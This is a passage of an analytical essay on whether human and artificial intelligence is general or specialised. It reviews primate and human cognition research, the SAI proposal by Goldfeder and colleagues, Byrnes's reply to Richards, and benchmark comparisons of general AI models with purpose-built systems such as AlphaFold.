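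They corrected for the number of articles about each species, since scientists who watch chimpanzees more will see them do more clever things. But this would not correct for any tendency to call the same behaviour "deception" more readily in a chimpanzee than in a lemur. There is also some evidence from individual cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave them a large set of tasks and found that individuals that did well on some tended to do well on others.

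*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews this research and finds it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but calls for better tests of what the correlations mean. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) objects that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not something in an animal's mind. *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, a commentary by Arden and Zietsch (2017), makes a similar point in its title. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) adds that misapplying the usual statistical methods can produce misleading results.

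The objection is correct because the primate results, like g in people, could have several explanations. For example, a species with a large brain could simply have many good modules. The results therefore count against modules that evolved independently, but not against modules that improved together.

### Learning from other people

A comparison of children with apes suggests that the breadth of human abilities may not begin with better general reasoning. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks involving physical objects, but the children did much better than both kinds of ape on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues argued that the results did not support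 general intelligence as the explanation, since it should have given the children an advantage on both kinds of task.

The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, so the test compared toddlers with much more experienced animals. The human testers may also have made the social tasks easier for the children. Even so, the result fits the view that people are specialised above all in learning from one another, and that this learning later makes them much better than apes at dealing with physical objects too.

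The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that people survive in so many places because each generation learns what earlier ones discovered, often without knowing why it works. He thinks intelligence alone is a poor substitute for this inherited knowledge. In 1861, for example, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate a local fern called nardoo, but apparently did not know how to prepare it so that it would nourish them.

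Burkart and colleagues also favour a cultural explanation, partly because it answers the objection that a general mind has too many possibilities to consider. A young animal that follows its mother doesn't have to test every plant, because it can see what she eats. It still has to practise what it sees, so Burkart and colleagues think natural selection for learning from others would also improve learning in general. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes a possible feedback loop in which reliance on social learning favours bigger brains and longer childhoods, which allow more social learning.

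Hassabis cited chess and the 747 as evidence of what human brains can do. No single brain could design a modern airliner from scratch, so the achievement partly belongs to a society that had accumulated knowledge over centuries. But access to that knowledge is not enough, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn calculus. People also need the ability to learn what their society knows. That ability may be specialised in how it works, because it depends on watching and listening to others, but it is general in what people can learn with it.

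### Skills our ancestors never needed

Even if human intelligence evolved for survival, it can be good for other things. Fingers did not evolve to play the piano, but people use them to play it. Biologists call a feature an exaptation if it is now useful for something other than what it evolved for. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and chess is much younger, so by Cosmides's reasoning neither has existed long enough for us to evolve a module for it. Nitrini (2024), in *Why did humans surpass all other primates?*, gives reading as an example of how culture changes the brain.

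Driving is another example, and LeCun himself, quoted by Currin, says that any 17-year-old can learn it with 20 hours of practice. Driving relies on eyesight and coordination that evolved for other purposes, but our ancestors did not need to drive to survive. If driving counts as a survival skill because it uses these older abilities, so does almost everything people do.

Burkart and colleagues explain how such skills can look innate. They distinguish primary modules, which evolve, from secondary modules, which people and animals acquire by practice. A cat's tendency to pounce on small moving things is primary, while an algebra student's routine for solving equations is secondary. Both can be quick and effortless, so speed and ease do not prove that a skill evolved. Variation between groups is better evidence that a skill was learned. For example, some chimpanzees see a stick as a possible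 tool, but genetically similar chimpanzees from groups that don't use tools do not.

Even this test does not show whether cheat detection evolved or is learned. The ability seems to exist in every culture, which suggests that it evolved, but people in every culture also trade favours, so children have the chance to learn it.

*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) gives evidence that human intelligence is specialised, but little of it concerns survival needs. The paper describes how narrow expertise can be. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart problems, and radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, expert players had more trouble adapting than beginners. People also often fail to apply an idea to a new subject. In one experiment, participants read about a general who split up his army to attack a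 fortress from several sides. Only 3 of 15 then thought of destroying a tumour with weak rays from several directions, though most people could do so when told the story was a hint.

This is good evidence that people's skills are narrower than they look. But a neurologist's specialty comes from training rather than evolution, since no hunter-gatherer had to read a brain scan. With different training, the same person could have become a cardiologist. A person's skills can therefore be narrow even when the range of skills they could have learned is wide.

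### Blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues say that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot see their own blind spots. But people can describe many tasks they are bad at, such as finding their way by echoes, remembering a thousand digits after one glance or picturing an object in four dimensions. People even discovered that they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

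Some blind spots take a long time to find. Cosmides and colleagues point out that the Earth seems flat and motionless to us, and that people took centuries to question such impressions. Intuition can therefore mislead a whole society, but slow reasoning and measurement can correct the error.

There may still be tasks that nobody can imagine. No example could refute this, because anyone who gave one would have imagined it. For the same reason, it isn't evidence for any particular limit. The possibility is a good reason not to claim that people can learn everything, but it gives little reason to think that what they can learn is narrow.

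### How much specialisation remains

Comparisons with other animals can't show that people are general over all possible tasks. Someone who speaks 12 languages speaks far more than most people do, but still understands less than 1 percent of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Likewise, people may be able to do far more kinds of tasks than chimpanzees, but still only a small fraction of all possible tasks.

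A modest version of the survival argument is therefore right. Evolution made some things much easier for people to learn than others, and it left people with limited memory, speed and senses. Hassabis could accept both points, since he grants that every finite system has to specialise to some degree.

The stronger version depends on what counts as a task we evolved for. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people have an "incredible ability to adapt" within the range of tasks we evolved for. If that range includes only things like finding food and avoiding predators, people clearly learn a great deal outside it, including calculus. If it includes anything people can learn with abilities that evolved for other reasons, the claim is true, but the range is no longer narrow.

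There are also useful tasks with a learnable pattern that people have not mastered unaided. Goldfeder and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Nobody can do this nearly as well unaided, however long they practise. But people built AlphaFold, so whether the task lies outside human ability depends on whether they are allowed to use their tools.

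## One general system or many specialists

A chatbot can also run AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape without having that skill itself. This matters for the practical question of whether the most capable AI will be one broad system or a set of narrow ones. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* describes a trade-off between being general and being efficient at particular tasks. If a general system loses little efficiency, it could do nearly everything, but if it loses a lot, specialists will handle most tasks.

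### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue from biology that natural selection tends to favour a close fit to local conditions, because an organism that can live in many environments never has the ideal combination of traits for any one of them. They think competition favours specialised companies in the same way and will favour specialised AI too, because customers will abandon a model that is too expensive or inaccurate at the task they need.

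The comparison is weaker for software because a program can load another program when its task changes, while a bird is left with the same beak when the seeds run out. Natural selection also favours specialists only while conditions stay the same. Generalists such as rats and crows, which eat almost anything, have thrived in cities.

Interference during training is a more direct argument for specialists. A neural network often adjusts the same parameters for every task it learns. Suppose one task would improve if a parameter rose by 3, and a second would improve if it fell by 2. Training on both raises it by 1, which makes the second task worse. Researchers call this negative transfer. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) adds that a task with far more data can dominate training at the expense of the others. It also cites computer vision research in which many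 seemingly related tasks harmed one another's performance.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested how much this matters for a small language model. After giving the model broad initial training, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make five specialists, and one generalist that practised all five fields together. Here is one test from each field, with scores in percent:

| Test | Specialist in that field | Generalist |
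|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Using software tools (BFCL v3) | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The generalist did better on six of the nine tests in the study, and programming was the main exception. The mathematics specialist beat the science specialist on the science questions, scoring 58.5 percent, perhaps because those questions require a lot of calculation. Training the generalist took about 10,000 hours of processor time, compared with 15,800 for the five specialists together. Someone who needed only mathematics could have trained that specialist in 4,800 hours.

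These specialists were not very narrow, since they had all first learned from the same 14 million examples on many subjects. The tasks also all involved text or code, so they were much more alike than folding proteins and folding laundry, the example Goldfeder and colleagues use. Still, the result suggests interference is a small problem across much of what language models do. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) similarly found that specialist language models typically did no better than generalists in the specialists' own fields.

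Goldfeder and colleagues answer that successful broad models are specialised inside. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as an acknowledgment that a single set of shared parameters has limits.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, checked which experts three such models used for nine subject areas, including mathematics and law. The same few experts received much of the router's weight in every subject. In one layer of a DeepSeek model, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 percent of the total. Other experts seemed to handle specialised vocabulary. Suppressing the dominant group in a single layer reduced the share of correct answers from 39 percent to 12, 9 or 3 percent, depending on the layer.

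The researchers didn't systematically suppress other experts for comparison, so some of the damage may come from suppressing any experts at all. They also usually recorded the routing at the last token of each multiple-choice question, and that token may look much the same whatever the subject. But the findings are a good reason not to assume that an "expert" in such a model specialises in a subject people would recognise.

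The appeal to internal specialisation also makes the claim hard to test. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to fall short of a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization". If a broad system did match the specialist, they could say it had specialised internally.

They also argue that planning quickly becomes intractable for a system that has to cope with any environment, while a narrow system can exploit the structure of its own problems. But a narrow system avoids the difficulty only if its own problems are easier, and some narrow problems aren't. Sokoban, a computer game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is in the worst case as hard as the general planning problem they cite.

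### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

They argue for specialisation, but this ability is very broad. A system that could learn to do every human task better than people would also be an AGI under most definitions based on learning. They expect only the finished skills to be narrow. One learner could produce a protein specialist and a laundry specialist, just as AlphaZero's training method produced separate networks for chess, shogi and Go.

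A system can score well on their metric without meeting their definition. Suppose one chess program reaches the level of a good club player within an hour but never improves, while another takes a week and then beats everyone. The first acquires skill faster, but only the second meets the definition. A usable metric would have to specify the level of skill to be reached and whether speed is measured in hours, examples or computing power. It would also need a rule about forgetting, since a system might learn each new task quickly by overwriting what it learned for the last.

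The biggest gap is that "utility" is not precisely defined, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. They included the term to exclude an endless supply of pointless tasks, and they mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions. They consider the choice largely separate from their argument, but it affects the measurement because a system's average speed depends on which tasks count as useful.

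SAI does not require any particular design, but its proponents favour systems that build a model of the world from unlabelled data. They are sceptical of models that write one token at a time because, LeCun has argued, errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and any mistake ruins the answer, a 100-token answer is right about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that a model cannot detect and correct its own mistakes, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to do so in training.

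### Building the specialist

In the same 2022 interview where he used the no free lunch theorem, Blake Richards doubted that any one system would ever predict protein folding, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about your grandmother's latest visit. Steven Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards* (2022) argues that this doubt comes from picturing the wrong kind of machine. Richards seems to imagine a trained network that either has a skill or lacks it, whereas Byrnes imagines something more like a very competent person, who can learn what they don't already know.

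Such a system would download AlphaFold if asked to fold a protein. If AlphaFold didn't exist, the system would start reading papers and textbooks to try to invent it. Byrnes therefore changes each item on Richards's list from doing a task to building a system that does it, which makes the list look less impossible.

One thought experiment concerns John von Neumann, a mathematician who also made major contributions to physics, economics and computing. With the scientific literature, a powerful computer and 30 years, the young von Neumann might build a leading program for folding proteins. With a robotics laboratory, he might instead build a robot traffic guard, and with money for land and staff, a factory for new materials. Although folding proteins and directing traffic share almost nothing, working out what kind of system would do each job and getting it built seem to have quite a lot in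 common.

Byrnes concludes that a machine able to do what von Neumann's brain did could manage all of this too. It could also copy itself when it had too much to do. If it were bad at writing advertisements, it could train another AI to write them well.

This argument looks for generality in research, engineering and management instead of in the end tasks. That is legitimate, because these are real abilities that people want from AI. It also weakens the argument from limited resources, since a system that can build specialists doesn't have to contain them all. However, Byrnes illustrates but doesn't demonstrate the claim that these abilities carry over between fields, and he says only "maybe" to each of von Neumann's projects. He suggests asking successful startup founders how many different things they had to figure out, which would leave out founders who failed because they could build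 a product but never learned to sell it.

Some tools also take more than ingenuity to build. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so anyone who set out to invent it in 1970 would have had to collect the data first. Other tasks leave no time to build a tool, as when a surgeon's patient suddenly starts bleeding.

Part of what Byrnes described has since happened. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) reports that laboratory tests confirmed binders for 14 of the 15 targets. Claude designed them by running specialist programs that protein designers already use, not by learning the physics of proteins.

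Claude also had a lot of help from its prompt, which contained about 30,000 tokens of advice on how to run such a project, including which tools to use and which scores to trust. Horsman thinks the prompt may be the most interesting part of the release. Claude was capable, but it relied on excellent instructions rather than working out the methods from a library, as von Neumann might have.

A month later, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that, in just under four weeks, an internal general-purpose model had made more than 30 specialist biology programs about four times faster on average. Improving such tools is harder than downloading them, but it is a much smaller achievement than inventing AlphaFold.

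### An archipelago of experts

Richards wondered whether anyone would call a society of specialists an AGI. Byrnes certainly would, if the system could find the specialists it needed and create new ones when necessary.

Kilov proposes a less demanding standard, under which AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of separate modules that share no principles. One might diagnose eye diseases, another organise deliveries and another read contracts. Kilov was replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing more with less. Their example is the inverse square law, a single idea that physicists apply to gravity, electric charge and sound. They would not count a huge collection of different calculators as intelligent.

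Kilov answers that human experts are often much like such a collection. In 1998, Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with a player he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, because this time both had computers to calculate tactics for them. Much of his advantage had come from calculation and familiar patterns, yet nobody would deny that his chess was intelligent. When a new tax law replaced an old one, expert accountants had more trouble applying it than novices did, which shows how rigid such expertise can be. Kilov argues that if we call brittle human expertise intelligent, we should say the same of a machine built from brittle experts.

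That seems fair for the word "intelligent", but the conclusion is about *general* intelligence, and Kasparov's chess skill was narrow. People's breadth comes largely from their ability to acquire new expertise, and Kilov's archipelago has no stated way to add another island. A hospital with a specialist for every known disease could be unable to treat a new one if nobody there did research. The archipelago could qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter if its islands covered most paid work, but it would not meet ARC Prize's definition, which requires learning.

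Relying on specialists doesn't by itself stop a system from being one intelligence. An architect can design a house even if engineers do the calculations. The more important question seems to be who chooses the specialists, combines their work and notices when they are wrong. In the binder project, Claude did much of this using instructions people had written. A task with no existing tool or manual would better test Claude's generality.

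Dividing up work can help even when one agent has every tool. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes an artificial market in which AI agents bid to do parts of financial research tasks. When the researchers added a generalist with all four available tools, the specialists still often won. The researchers attribute this to the generalist having to spread its limited instructions over too many jobs. This is a reason to divide work into roles, but not much of a reason to train a different model for each role, because one model could fill many of them with different instructions.

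### Broad models against purpose-built ones

In mathematics, general models have quickly overtaken specialist ones. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five, enough for gold, though it had received extra training in mathematics. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, which people also use for office work, had solved nearly all the problems in the top tier of the FrontierMath benchmark.

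OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, from the same month, is harder to classify. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it over 88 hours. If the agents were copies of one model, they could count as either a single system or a very large team.

OpenAI has compared specialized and general systems fairly directly in programming. Its engineers designed special strategies for a system called o1-ioi, which competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and placed in the 49th percentile. In February 2025, the company reported that o3, a newer general model, reached the gold-medal standard on the same contest without those strategies. The comparison shows that a better general model mattered more than the strategies, not that the strategies were useless. Claude Fable 5.1, which led GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's software engineering index, is also a general model.

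Specialists still lead in predicting protein structure. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) reports that most of the methods that did well in the sixteenth round of CASP, the field's main contest, used some version of AlphaFold. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2, another purpose-built model. Biohub says ESMFold2 predicts how antibodies attach to their targets better than AlphaFold 3 does.

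The seventeenth round of the international protein structure prediction competition ended recently in Rome. According to Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Chinese team came first in several categories with EnsembleFold, which runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best result. EnsembleFold is somewhat like a small group of specialists, though all its programs deal with molecular structure.

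General models predict protein structures much better than one might expect. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on proteins from the sixteenth CASP round and scored how closely their predictions matched the real shapes, from 0 to 100. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 when it could search databases of known proteins, but only 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, agents came close to the specialist model AlphaFold 3 on proteins that resembled known ones, but scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 when a search found no similar structure.

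The rules did not let the agents run other neural networks, so the benchmark measures what they can do alone. By Byrnes's standard this is the wrong test, because a sensible agent would just run AlphaFold. The benchmark does test whether a general model can replace a specialist, and so far general models cannot do so for unfamiliar proteins.

Researchers also disagree about how general models perform so well. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that they mostly remember biological data from their training. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the start of little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid, the building block of proteins. Fable 5.2 beat every openly available protein model in the comparison. The latest Claude models could also predict 56 proteins that had no close earlier relatives and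 became public only after the models were trained. These models had therefore learned patterns that apply to new proteins, although predicting the next amino acid is a different task from predicting a protein's shape.

The best-known AI systems for weather forecasting are built specifically for it. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records and beat the leading conventional system, a physical simulation, on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. Both systems were built only for weather, so GraphCast's success is weak evidence about what a general model could learn from the same records.

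### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson," the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on what people know about a subject. In chess, for example, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs built around human understanding of the game.

People who expect one general system can cite this lesson because general systems keep overtaking those with hand-built expertise, as o3 overtook o1-ioi. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but distinguish knowing about a subject from specializing in it. They argue that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

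Sutton's lesson favours general *methods*, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. For example, Biohub trained ESMC, the model behind ESMFold2, much as companies train chatbots, but on about 2.8 billion protein sequences instead of ordinary text.

Tu's results suggest that a chatbot can learn protein sequences along with everything else and still beat models that learned only proteins, so specialising may not always be better. The chatbot, Fable 5.2, may have used far more computation than those models, so the comparison doesn't show which would win with equal resources. But resources are seldom equal in practice. Companies can spend more on a model that a billion people might use than on one for biologists, which may give broad models an advantage even where specialising would be more efficient.

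More computation may not be what protein prediction needs most. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026) attributes the field's slower progress to its reliance on one clue, which is that parts of a protein that touch when it folds tend to change together over the course of evolution. A protein's relatives therefore give hints about its shape. Sutton warned about this kind of reliance, but according to the essay, a shortage of computing power doesn't explain the slowdown. It estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost only about $80,000 at 2026 prices, which is what Anthropic allowed Claude to spend on computing for eight binder targets. At that price, there is little reason for a general system to learn to predict protein structures itself when it can run a specialist model.
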